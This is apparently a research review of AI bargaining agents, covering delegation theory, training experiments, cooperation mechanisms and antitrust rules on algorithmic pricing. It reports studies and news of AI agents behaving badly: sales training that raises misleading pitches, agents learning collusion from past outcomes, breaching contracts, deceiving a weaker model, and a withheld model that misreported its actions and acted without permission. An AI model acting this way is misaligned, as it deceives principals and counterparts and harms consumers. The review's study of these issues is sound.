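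Haggling over a known surplus resembles competing on quantity, because a counterpart that expects an agent to hold out does best to concede. So a shop might want a hard agent when it buys from suppliers and a soft one when it sets prices against a rival. A vendor that sells the shop one general-purpose model for both jobs faces pressure to make it both harder and softer. The vendor may do best to offer a model that customers can adjust for each job, as they already can by prompting an agent to act more or less patient.

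### Can the other side tell which agent it faces?

Schelling's buyer gains from her $50 limit only if the seller believes it. Suppose the seller's agent insists on the usual $70 unless it can verify the limit. The buyer gains $50 if the agent can verify it and nothing if it can't, because the sale fails. An ordinary agent would gain her $30, so the limit leaves her better off only if the seller's agent can verify it more than 60% of the time. The limit must also be hard to change. The buyer can edit a prompt in seconds, so a seller's agent may reasonably wait to see whether she raises the limit.

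In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) studied agents whose contracts the other side cannot see. He found that a secret contract doesn't work as a commitment if everybody knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences and that some contract would solve the usual problems between them. These conditions typically fail, and then a rule the principal adopted for another reason may also commit the agent.

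AI agents may often be committed in this way. A firm worried about costly mistakes might forbid its agent from spending more than $80 without human approval. If most firms have such rules, sellers' agents may treat $80 as a real limit even though they can't see the firm's prompt. A vendor's alignment tuning could have a similar effect, because the vendor does it for general reasons and the user can't undo it with an instruction during one negotiation.

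Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations where hidden delegation is worthwhile. The benefit depends on whether the parties may meet again, how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions. A prompt that forbids paying more than $50 is an instruction, while training an agent by rewarding it for the money it wins is closer to an incentive.

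The population example assumed that agents couldn't recognize each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, examined what changes when they can. In their model, people meet at random and act on their preferences, which may differ from what benefits them. Preferences that lead to better results become more common. A stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences, but if they can't, it must be an equilibrium, which may be wasteful.

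In the 60% case, a market of hard agents is stable when agents can't recognize each other, because a nice newcomer gets $15 instead of $18. When they can, a newcomer could be nice only to its own kind. It would get $18 from hard agents and $30 from other newcomers like itself, so its kind would spread. Recognition helps only agents that act on it, so a hard agent can still get $45 from one that is nice to everybody.

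Dekel and colleagues found that wasteful equilibria can become unstable if people have even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that these equilibria stay stable if people instead receive only a nearly uninformative signal, however often it arrives. This suggests that a marketplace might discourage hardness more by reliably identifying a few agents than by giving every agent a vague hint about its counterpart.

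It is unclear how well a counterpart can identify an agent in practice. A large retailer that has negotiated with thousands of agents might recognize some models by their opening offers or pattern of concessions, but someone selling one bike lacks that experience. An agent can also make false claims about itself, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allows a developer to have a chatbot conceal which model it runs on. Even a counterpart that identifies the model correctly may not know the prompt, which can matter about as much.

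### Training an agent to win customers

The theory so far concerns principals who choose hardness. A firm might also make its agent less considerate unintentionally by training it to succeed. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated customers, who compared two pitches and chose one.

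El and Zou trained the model in two ways. One used the pitches that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that had led to them. The other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new pitches for misrepresentation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies.

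The table gives the sales results for the two training methods in that order. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of comparisons with its untrained version.

| Model and audience | Gain in win rate, points | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | +0.1, +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Llama, biographies | +6.3, +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
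| Qwen, demographic profiles | +4.0, +7.8 | 1.2% | 1.3%, 1.2% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | +8.8, +7.1 | 2.4% | 2.7%, 3.6% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. People also preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions to the untrained model's 56% of the time.

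The increases were small, however. El and Zou's headline result for sales is a gain of 6.3 percentage points alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

Sales and dishonesty also didn't consistently rise together. With the first audience, Qwen misled customers noticeably more often but gained almost none. With the second, it gained many more customers and its honesty barely changed. The training may therefore have taught the models to write more enthusiastically, which sometimes led them to invent details, whether or not this won customers.

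Results on the other tasks were mixed too. With the first audience, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under the second training method, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With the second audience, election disinformation did not rise on average.

El and Zou measured honesty rather than willingness to concede, so they didn't show that market training makes an agent hold out for a better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing this, because rewarding a model for its share of the surplus made it harder and less honest. El and Zou also point out that simulated training will be more like the real market once AI agents do the buying. A seller who knew which model most buyers used could then train against that model directly.

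### Learning from what worked last time

An agent that keeps a record of past results and reads it before acting can change its behavior without new training. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether such records would override what a model had learned in alignment training.

In one experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that refused kept what they had. Colluding therefore made money on average if it succeeded more than half the time. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what the others had done and what they had earned.

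The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude. When four colluders were enough to succeed, 76.8% of the original agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% and 35.7% for two trained versions. The trained agents then began to collude more. In one run, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

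The agents learned to collude when it was profitable and to stop when it wasn't. If bargaining agents learn from their records in the same way, they could become harder in markets where tough demands succeed and softer where such demands lead to impasse. A firm could cause this drift without deciding to, for example by giving its agent a file of past negotiations and their results.

Han and colleagues' bargaining experiment produced a different kind of drift. Eight agents negotiated over a single number for six rounds, some assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. They rated and commented on each other's proposals, and highly rated proposals had more influence on the number. The researchers counted a violation whenever an agent proposed leaving the number unchanged or moving it the wrong way.

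GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-4B-Thinking without extra training violated their roles more often over time. The GPT models mostly kept to their roles at first, then often began to abandon them around the third round. Violations were most likely when one agent faced seven opponents. In a real negotiation, these agents would have let down their principals by giving in. A version of the Qwen model that the researchers trained to stay in its role had few violations throughout.

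Experience can make an agent softer or harder. A principal whose agent concedes under pressure has good reason to want it firmer, and a vendor could make it firmer without making it less honest.

### What holds hardness back

The most direct cost of using a hard agent is lost deals. In the population example, a hard agent always reaches a deal with a nice one. If some of these negotiations fail, the first principal to try a hard agent gains only if $45 times the closing rate exceeds $30, so the agent must close more than two-thirds of them. Below that rate, a market of nice agents is stable without protection. A vendor might still sell hard agents to customers who look only at the price per completed deal.

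Hard bargaining costs even more when the parties could deal again. Suppose a supplier gains only $15 from a deal with a hard agent and refuses to trade with that buyer again. The hard agent has gained $45 once, while a nice one would gain $30 each time. If each deal has a chance *r* of leading to another, the nice agent can expect 30 / (1 − *r*) in total, which exceeds $45 when *r* is above one-third. That chance is well above one-third for a factory that orders parts every month, and well below it for somebody buying a used bike from a stranger. A large retailer with thousands of small suppliers may be willing to lose some of them, because it can find replacements.

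Both sides of many deals may use the same vendor's products, which gives the vendor some reason to care about counterparts. The owner of the bike might pay for the same assistant that has just talked him down to $45. Some principals also care about their own reputations. One Project Deal participant didn't want coworkers to think of him as a haggler. A procurement department may instead prefer a vendor known for tough agents. Concern for brand is therefore likely to restrain consumer assistants more than specialized business tools.

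Liability mostly discourages dishonesty. El and Zou note that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, which could cover an invented silicone case. An agent that truthfully refuses to go above $50 deceives nobody. If the law punishes lies but not stubbornness, vendors will have a reason to build agents that are honest and hard. Vendors may not be liable for the lies either, since OpenAI's terms make users liable for the transactions their Dots carry out.

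Marketplaces could exclude agents that behave badly, but their interests differ from those of buyers and sellers. A site that takes 5% of each sale earns $3.50 when the bike sells for $70 and nothing when the talks fail. It would lose fees if pairs of hard agents reached a deal only 30% of the time, so it might ban agents that tie up sellers and rarely buy. But if a hard seller's agent gets $85 from a nice buyer's agent, the site earns $4.25 and has little reason to object unless buyers start to leave. A ban is also easier to enforce against specific conduct, such as prompt injection or backing out of agreed deals, than against toughness in general.

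### Are vendors selling hardness?

Competition did not stop OpenAI from holding back a model that failed the company's own safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

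The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. An agent with these faults might tell a buyer that the seller had refused $60 when the agent had never made that offer, or agree to a price the buyer hadn't approved.

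OpenAI's decision shows that a leading vendor will delay a release rather than ship an agent its own users can't trust. It doesn't show whether a vendor would give up a model that was loyal to its users and hard only on everyone else. Users suffer directly from an agent that misleads them, so fixing that fault is good for business as well as safety, but they have no reason to complain when an agent gets them $10 more from a stranger.

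Vendors under similar pressure can also make different choices. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over concerns that its upcoming model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing for expected share offerings. Because the pause was about cybersecurity, the episode is only indirect evidence about how vendors would treat bargaining.

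It is unclear whether any vendor sells hardness as a feature. The measured differences between vendors' models could come from skill or from training meant for other purposes. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's flagship was a tough buyer but a soft seller, an odd design for a vendor that wanted to advertise toughness. Stronger evidence that vendors sell hardness would be a vendor charging extra for an agent because it leaves counterparts with less, or deliberately training a model to concede less than its standard version.

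Vendors already sell tools that customers could use to make agents harder. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election data, OpenAI's service rejected the data, but they report no comparable restriction on training a model to make sales. A company that builds negotiation software could therefore make its own agents harder and sell them to large buyers, while the underlying model's vendor kept offering a considerate one.

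## Can an agent be fair without being exploited?

An agent can be fair to its counterparts and still protect its principal if its designer limits what it gives away or makes its cooperation depend on how the counterpart behaves. Which approach works depends mostly on whether the two sides will meet again and whether anyone can enforce their promises. An agent that is nice to everyone can be exploited. In the earlier market of nice and hard agents, a nice agent got only $15 of the $60 when it met a hard one, because it gave way no matter what the other side did.

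### Loyal on price, honest in statements

A lawyer negotiating for a client need not be generous to the other side, but she may not lie to it. Rule 4.1 in US states' codes of conduct for lawyers forbids knowingly false statements of material fact. Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that help the other side, according to the comments on Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*. Washington Courts add that a partly true but misleading statement can count as a misrepresentation.

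The rule leaves room for haggling. By convention, estimates of what something is worth or what a client would settle for are not ordinarily statements of material fact. Todd, in an ethics column for the D.C. Bar, calls this "a degree of guile". The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws the line at specific, verifiable falsehoods, such as a misstated cost.

Suppose both agents in the bike sale follow this rule. The buyer's agent may open at $50, call $80 too much and decline to discuss her $100 limit, but it may not invent a rival offer of $55. The seller's agent may ask $90 without mentioning that the owner would take $40. It may not call the frame sound if it knows about the crack. A vendor would probably also ban tactics that rules for human lawyers rarely need to cover, such as prompt injection.

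The claim that the buyer "can't go above $60" is harder to classify. A lawyer could probably defend it as a statement about an acceptable settlement. *PieArena* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, counts any false claim about one's own limits or alternatives as a lie. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study that trains agents to guard their principals' information, describes the boundary between strategic ambiguity and deception as an open question. A vendor could adopt *PieArena*'s stricter standard and lose little, because an agent can always decline to answer.

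The honest advocate can offer less than the buyer's limit without lying, because an offer is not a claim about anything. In the split-the-difference game from the theory section, it can offer $75 for a bike worth $100 to the buyer. Against another guarded agent, it earns her almost twice as much on average as an agent that always names her true limit.

The advocate gives up the profit from successful lies. Suppose the two sides would otherwise settle at $70, and an invented rival offer would lower the price to $55 if the seller's agent believed it. If a lie that fails does the buyer no harm, honesty costs the buyer up to $15. If the seller's agent walks away when it sees through the lie, lying pays only if the chance of being believed is more than two-thirds.

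In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, most of the untrained agents that knew the other side's limit misled that side and still got less than half the surplus. Training made talk more profitable, at least for buyers. In one test, trained buyers' agents lowered the price by 22% of the surplus when both sides could send messages, but by 1% when they could exchange only numbers. For the bike, that is $13 versus less than $1. A rule against lying would reduce such an agent's gains less than a ban on messages would, because some persuasion is truthful.

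The advocate's rules work in a one-off deal with a stranger because they don't depend on who the counterpart is. A hard agent gains little by pretending to be friendly, since the advocate never pays extra for friendliness. But two advocates still guard their limits, so they miss trades with a small surplus.

An advocate also needs to be able to keep a secret. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether personal agents met duties that the law imposes on human agents, such as loyalty and confidentiality, in 1,764 scenarios including refunds, bills and private sales. Across all models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty, and individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. For a simple rule-based agent, one sentence disclosing the principal's limit eliminated everything it would otherwise have gained.

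Liu's counterparts followed a formula that made full use of any disclosed limit, but language models may use one less effectively. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents told about the other side's preferences understood them accurately but did not reliably get better deals. A leak may therefore do little harm against many current agents, but a great deal against one built to exploit it.

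### Trust that the other side can lose

When the same parties deal repeatedly, an agent can offer more trust than an advocate would and withdraw it if the counterpart abuses it. The simplest version is tit-for-tat, which did well in Axelrod's tournaments. The agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move, so it punishes a betrayal once and forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again.

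In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. When an agent that always cooperates plays one that always defects, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat earns 9 against the same defector, 1 point less than it would have earned by defecting throughout, and the defector's total falls to 14.

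A player who betrays a tit-for-tat agent once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round while making amends. Betrayal therefore loses points on average if the chance of another round is above two-thirds, but it gains points in a one-off sale, where there is no next round.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train this behavior into language models. They first had copies of a model learn by playing each other, rewarding each copy only for its own score. Models from several developers all became greedy in every game.

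Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each move. A move's *advantage* is how much better a player does after it than that player does on average. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

own advantage now + *β* × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now),

where recent rounds count more in the sum and *β* sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive, so training also reinforces moves that help the other player. If the agent has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. With *β* = 0, every run ended in greed.

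Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used two bargaining games of ten rounds each. In Split No-Comm, players claim hats, books and balls, which are worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player. Both players know all the values, and if they claim more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player draws a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims, and their combined score is highest when both are honest about their hands and the winner takes all the coins.

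The table gives average points per round. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and always-cooperative agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents were trained in the ordinary way, and the cooperative agents were trained with a reward for the two players' combined score.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Always-cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
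| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and always-cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

When conditional agents met each other, they gained much more than greedy agents did, and they lost only slightly to greedy opponents. If a market contained only these two types and worked like Trust-and-Split, a principal would do better with a conditional agent once about a tenth of the other principals had one. But in the one-off market described earlier, hard agents could take over completely. The conditional agents were also not entirely fair, because they took more than their share from agents that always cooperated.

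Piche and colleagues also trained a small model to beat a fixed opponent. After about 50 training steps, it began winning against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they ran with little reasoning. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. When they used the same kind of training against an Advantage Alignment agent, the small model learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the most profitable reply.

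The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still produced greedy agents. Those two runs lower the average in the table, and the six successful runs must have scored about 46 points. The results cover only one family of small models, and when the researchers tried the method on a model from another family, its output became garbled. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two bargaining games.

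Lies are also harder to detect in haggling than in these games. After every round of Trust-and-Split, both players saw each other's hands and claims, so they could tell whether the other had lied. A buyer's agent that hears "$80 is my lowest price" may never find out whether the seller was greedy or really had a high cost. Conditional cooperation therefore works better for conduct that the other side can check, such as paying on time or describing goods accurately, than for price.

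### Promises that someone enforces

Two strangers can still cooperate in a one-off deal if a contract changes what they gain from cheating. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 3 points. A lone defector then ends up with 2 points and the victim with 3. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

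*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four games of this type. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no support. Repeated play with the same partner raised the average to 0.59. When partners changed every round and players could see a new partner's recent record, the average was 0.32. When players could propose and accept binding contracts, it was 0.80.

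A contract that nobody enforces achieves much less. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had three recent models carry out catering contracts over eleven simulated weeks, with instructions to maximize their own gain. Their counterparts kept every promise unless the model broke one first. The models still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfill did not reduce the breaches.

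When the researchers told the models not to breach first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The models also earned less, so a principal who cares only about money has a reason to leave such instructions out.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can write contracts that a program enforces. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching color for each step. One starts with almost only red chips and the other with almost only blue ones. Each player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Either can promise to use its own chips for the other's later steps, but without a contract it can break that promise. The six models, which played only against copies of themselves,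 broke 32% of such promises on average. The rates ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

The agents did worst on asymmetric boards, where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Without contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than if they hadn't traded.

In the most successful type of contract, the players agreed on who would pay for which squares, and the program transferred the chips automatically. Across all boards, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On asymmetric boards, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. The contracts protected the player who depended on a promise but gave the stronger player little reason to sign, so a principal in the stronger position would want a share of the gain.

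The form of the contract mattered too. On boards where both players needed help, they both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. When another model instead interpreted the players' conversation at each step, the rate fell to 46%. The agents often cited their agreement as a reason to refuse further trades, even when the agreement didn't cover all the squares they needed.

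An enforceable contract can also be one-sided. Some contracts let players share the points they earned for reaching the goal, and on 39% of asymmetric boards only one player received any of those points. The stronger player did particularly well with take-it-or-leave-it demands.

Enforcement helps less when the problem is private information. Two candid agents do better than two guarded ones in the split-the-difference game, so both principals would gain from a contract requiring candor. An auditor could check that each agent discloses the limit in its prompt, but a buyer whose real limit is $100 could type $75 into the prompt, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

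### Redirecting threats

Some hard agents threaten to cause damage. Suppose the seller's agent threatens to post a false review of the buyer unless she pays $10 more. Posting it would take $5 worth of the seller's effort and cost the buyer $50. If her agent gives in 60% of the time and the seller's agent otherwise carries out the threat, she loses $26 on average, $20 of it from reviews that the seller's agent posts.

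A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal the buyer gives her agent, to prevent something that wouldn't actually harm her. She might tell it to treat the seller burning $5 of his own money as seriously as the false review. The seller's agent can then threaten to burn $5 instead, and the threat will succeed as often as before. When it fails, the seller loses $5 and the buyer loses nothing, so her average loss falls from $26 to $6. The seller still gains $4 on average, so he has no reason to object.

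Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. They compared four methods:

- a prompt explaining the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way
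- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers that in a fresh conversation
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step

Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step procedure came close, and the prompt alone did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations with no threat, it changed the models' willingness to prevent money from burning by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

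The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. No counterpart chose which threat to make, so the experiments show that an agent can have a surrogate goal but not that anyone would target it. The seller's agent must also believe that the buyer's agent cares about burned money, although the buyer doesn't. Even then, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but they did not test this.

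A surrogate goal helps little against the most common threat in haggling, walking away. If the seller leaves, the buyer doesn't get the bike, and no harmless substitute would prevent that.

### Strangers, disguises and outsiders

A hard agent can exploit conditional trust by changing its name. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating, so an agent that cheats once and returns under a new name can collect the 5 points every time. It could also behave well until the stakes are high. A supplier's agent might honor nine orders worth $100 each, then keep the payment for a $10,000 order without delivering the goods. The nine good deliveries are weak evidence of honesty, because cheating on them would have gained the supplier little. A buyer's agent can limit such losses by starting with small orders, or by having a third party hold the payment until the goods arrive.

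Agents also differ in how quickly they notice bad faith. When Sajja and Zimmermann paired the models with customers that never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to supply anything and lost nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 points before it stopped. Surrogate goals are safer in this respect. A stranger who doesn't know about the goal will make an ordinary threat, and the principal is no worse off than without the goal.

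Binding contracts don't remove differences in skill, so a skilled model may honor every promise and still get the better terms. When contracts were available, the best model Tewolde and colleagues tested averaged 1.14 on their scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

| Design | Protects the principal | Protects total surplus | Protects outsiders |
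|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advocate | Yes, if it can keep her limit private | Partly, since guarded agents still miss small trades | Only if its rules forbid tactics that harm them |
| Conditional cooperation | Yes, in repeated deals, apart from early losses | Yes, if each side can see what the other did | No |
| Binding contract | From broken promises, but not from bad terms | Yes, if it covers the right actions | No |
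| Surrogate goal | From the damage of threats, if the other side believes in the goal | Yes, where threats would cause damage | Only if the original threat would have hurt them too |

Conditional cooperation and binding contracts can harm outsiders, because rival sellers could use either to keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues give the same warning about their own results.

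## What could regulators do?

Antitrust law deals with the harm to customers when rival shops' agents keep the price of a bike at $82 instead of $61. Professional duties to clients deal with the harm to a buyer whose own agent pays $80 for a bike it could have bought for $60. The law of deception and contract deals with the harm to a buyer when the seller's agent lies about a cracked frame. A rule that reduces one of these harms can make another worse.

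US federal law has recognized deals made by software since 2000, so Anthropic overstated the gap in contract law when it wrote, after Project Deal, that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The statement is more accurate about what an AI agent's supplier owes the person the agent represents.

### High prices that nobody agreed to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two bike shop owners who agree to charge $82 violate it. But they can legally reach the same price if each just watches the other's prices and decides that a price war isn't worth it, because US courts do not accept matching prices alone as proof of an agreement.

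Pricing agents make it easier to reach $82 legally. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without any contact. When Anthropic's pricing agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices in writing, but a court would still have to decide whether owners who never saw those messages had agreed to anything. When the agents could only match each other's public listings, there were no messages for an investigator to find.

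An older reason for insisting on an agreement comes from Donald Turner, later the head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals would react. With software, a court could come close to such an order by forbidding a shop to show its agent the rival's prices. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, that change made prices much more competitive. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington went further and proposed banning pricing algorithms that sustain high prices, using tests of the software instead of evidence of an agreement.

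The drawback of hiding prices is that a shop's agent can't match discounts it doesn't know about. The effect of hiding them also varied widely between runs, so a regulator would need to test a particular agent in conditions like those of its market before requiring it. Bichler and colleagues argue that such an audit must examine how a firm deploys its agent as well as the model and the prompt.

### What the RealPage cases settled

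The best-known US cases concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords, and proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would have to:

- stop using competitors' nonpublic data to determine rents when the software runs
- train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old
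- stop modeling local effects for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices

A court-appointed monitor would check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025). Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* explains that the settlement would last seven years, or four if the Justice Department decided oversight was no longer needed. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. The company later argued that the deal also resolved several states' claims. In September 2026 the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

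In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because these defendants settled, the case produced no final judgment on whether RealPage's rent-pricing software broke the law. A legal expert told Strupp that the case was "not the final word necessarily".

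In August 2025, however, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels could ignore its recommendations. So using the same supplier as a competitor does not by itself break US antitrust law.

The RealPage terms mainly restrict confidential data, so most of them would not affect two bike shops whose agents read each other's public prices. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices from public data is still price fixing. The term about features that limit price cuts is more relevant. A vendor could ship a pricing agent with a default instruction not to "undermine profitability", and in Fish and colleagues' experiments that phrase was enough to bring profits close to the monopoly level.

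### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to gasoline companies, describes a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term.

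If both bike shops use the same vendor's model and each feeds it the other's posted prices, the model might well count as a common pricing algorithm. But the shops have not broken either rule if they made no agreement with each other and nobody coerced them. A shop that builds its own tool is safer still, because the bill does not affect firms that use their own proprietary pricing tools, according to the legislature's analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. "Price" includes pay, so the rules could also apply to employers that negotiate salaries through a shared agent.

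The larger change is that the complaint in a California lawsuit now only has to make an agreement plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, say that the same conduct is prohibited as before but the pleading standard is lower. A customer of the two shops could therefore get further into a case, perhaps far enough to obtain the agents' notes, but would still have to prove an agreement to win.

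New York's law is stricter but applies only to housing. It amends the state's antitrust act and took effect on December 15, 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*. A landlord may break it by knowingly or recklessly basing a rent on the software's recommendation, even without adopting the recommended figure, according to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*. The law also covers a company that operates a tool with a "coordinating function" for separate landlords.

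RealPage has challenged the New York law, arguing that its ban on advice violates free speech. In March 2026, the state was still asking the court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*. The outcome matters for AI agents because much of their output is also advice. A law restricting what an agent may do with a price will probably be easier to defend than one restricting what it may recommend.

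### The European and British positions

EU law prohibits agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. A concerted practice still requires some contact or shared understanding, so a firm that merely adapts to rivals' public prices does nothing illegal. In the Eturas case of 2016, a booking platform told Lithuanian travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it.

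Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its pricing algorithm, just as it cannot by blaming an employee under its control. If two shops' agents agree in a private channel to charge $82, the owners probably can't defend themselves by showing that they never read the messages.

UK competition law has a similar prohibition. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined a seller of posters on Amazon that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The case was easy because people had made the agreement. In harder cases, the CMA can conduct a market investigation and then order changes in a market that works badly, even if nobody has broken the law. But an investigation can take well over a year, and sellers may have replaced their agents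 several times by then.

| Rule | Rivals pool confidential data | Rivals share software that uses public data | Rivals' separate agents keep prices high without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed RealPage settlement | Restricts RealPage | Restricts features that align prices | Does not apply |
| California's AB 325 | Prohibits it with an agreement or coercion | Prohibits it with an agreement or coercion | Does not apply |
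| New York's rent law | Prohibits it for housing | Probably prohibits it for housing | Probably does not apply |
| EU competition law | Usually prohibits it | Depends on contact or shared understanding | Does not prohibit it |
| UK competition law | Usually prohibits it | Depends on contact or shared understanding | Allows remedies after a market investigation |

### What an agent's supplier could owe the user

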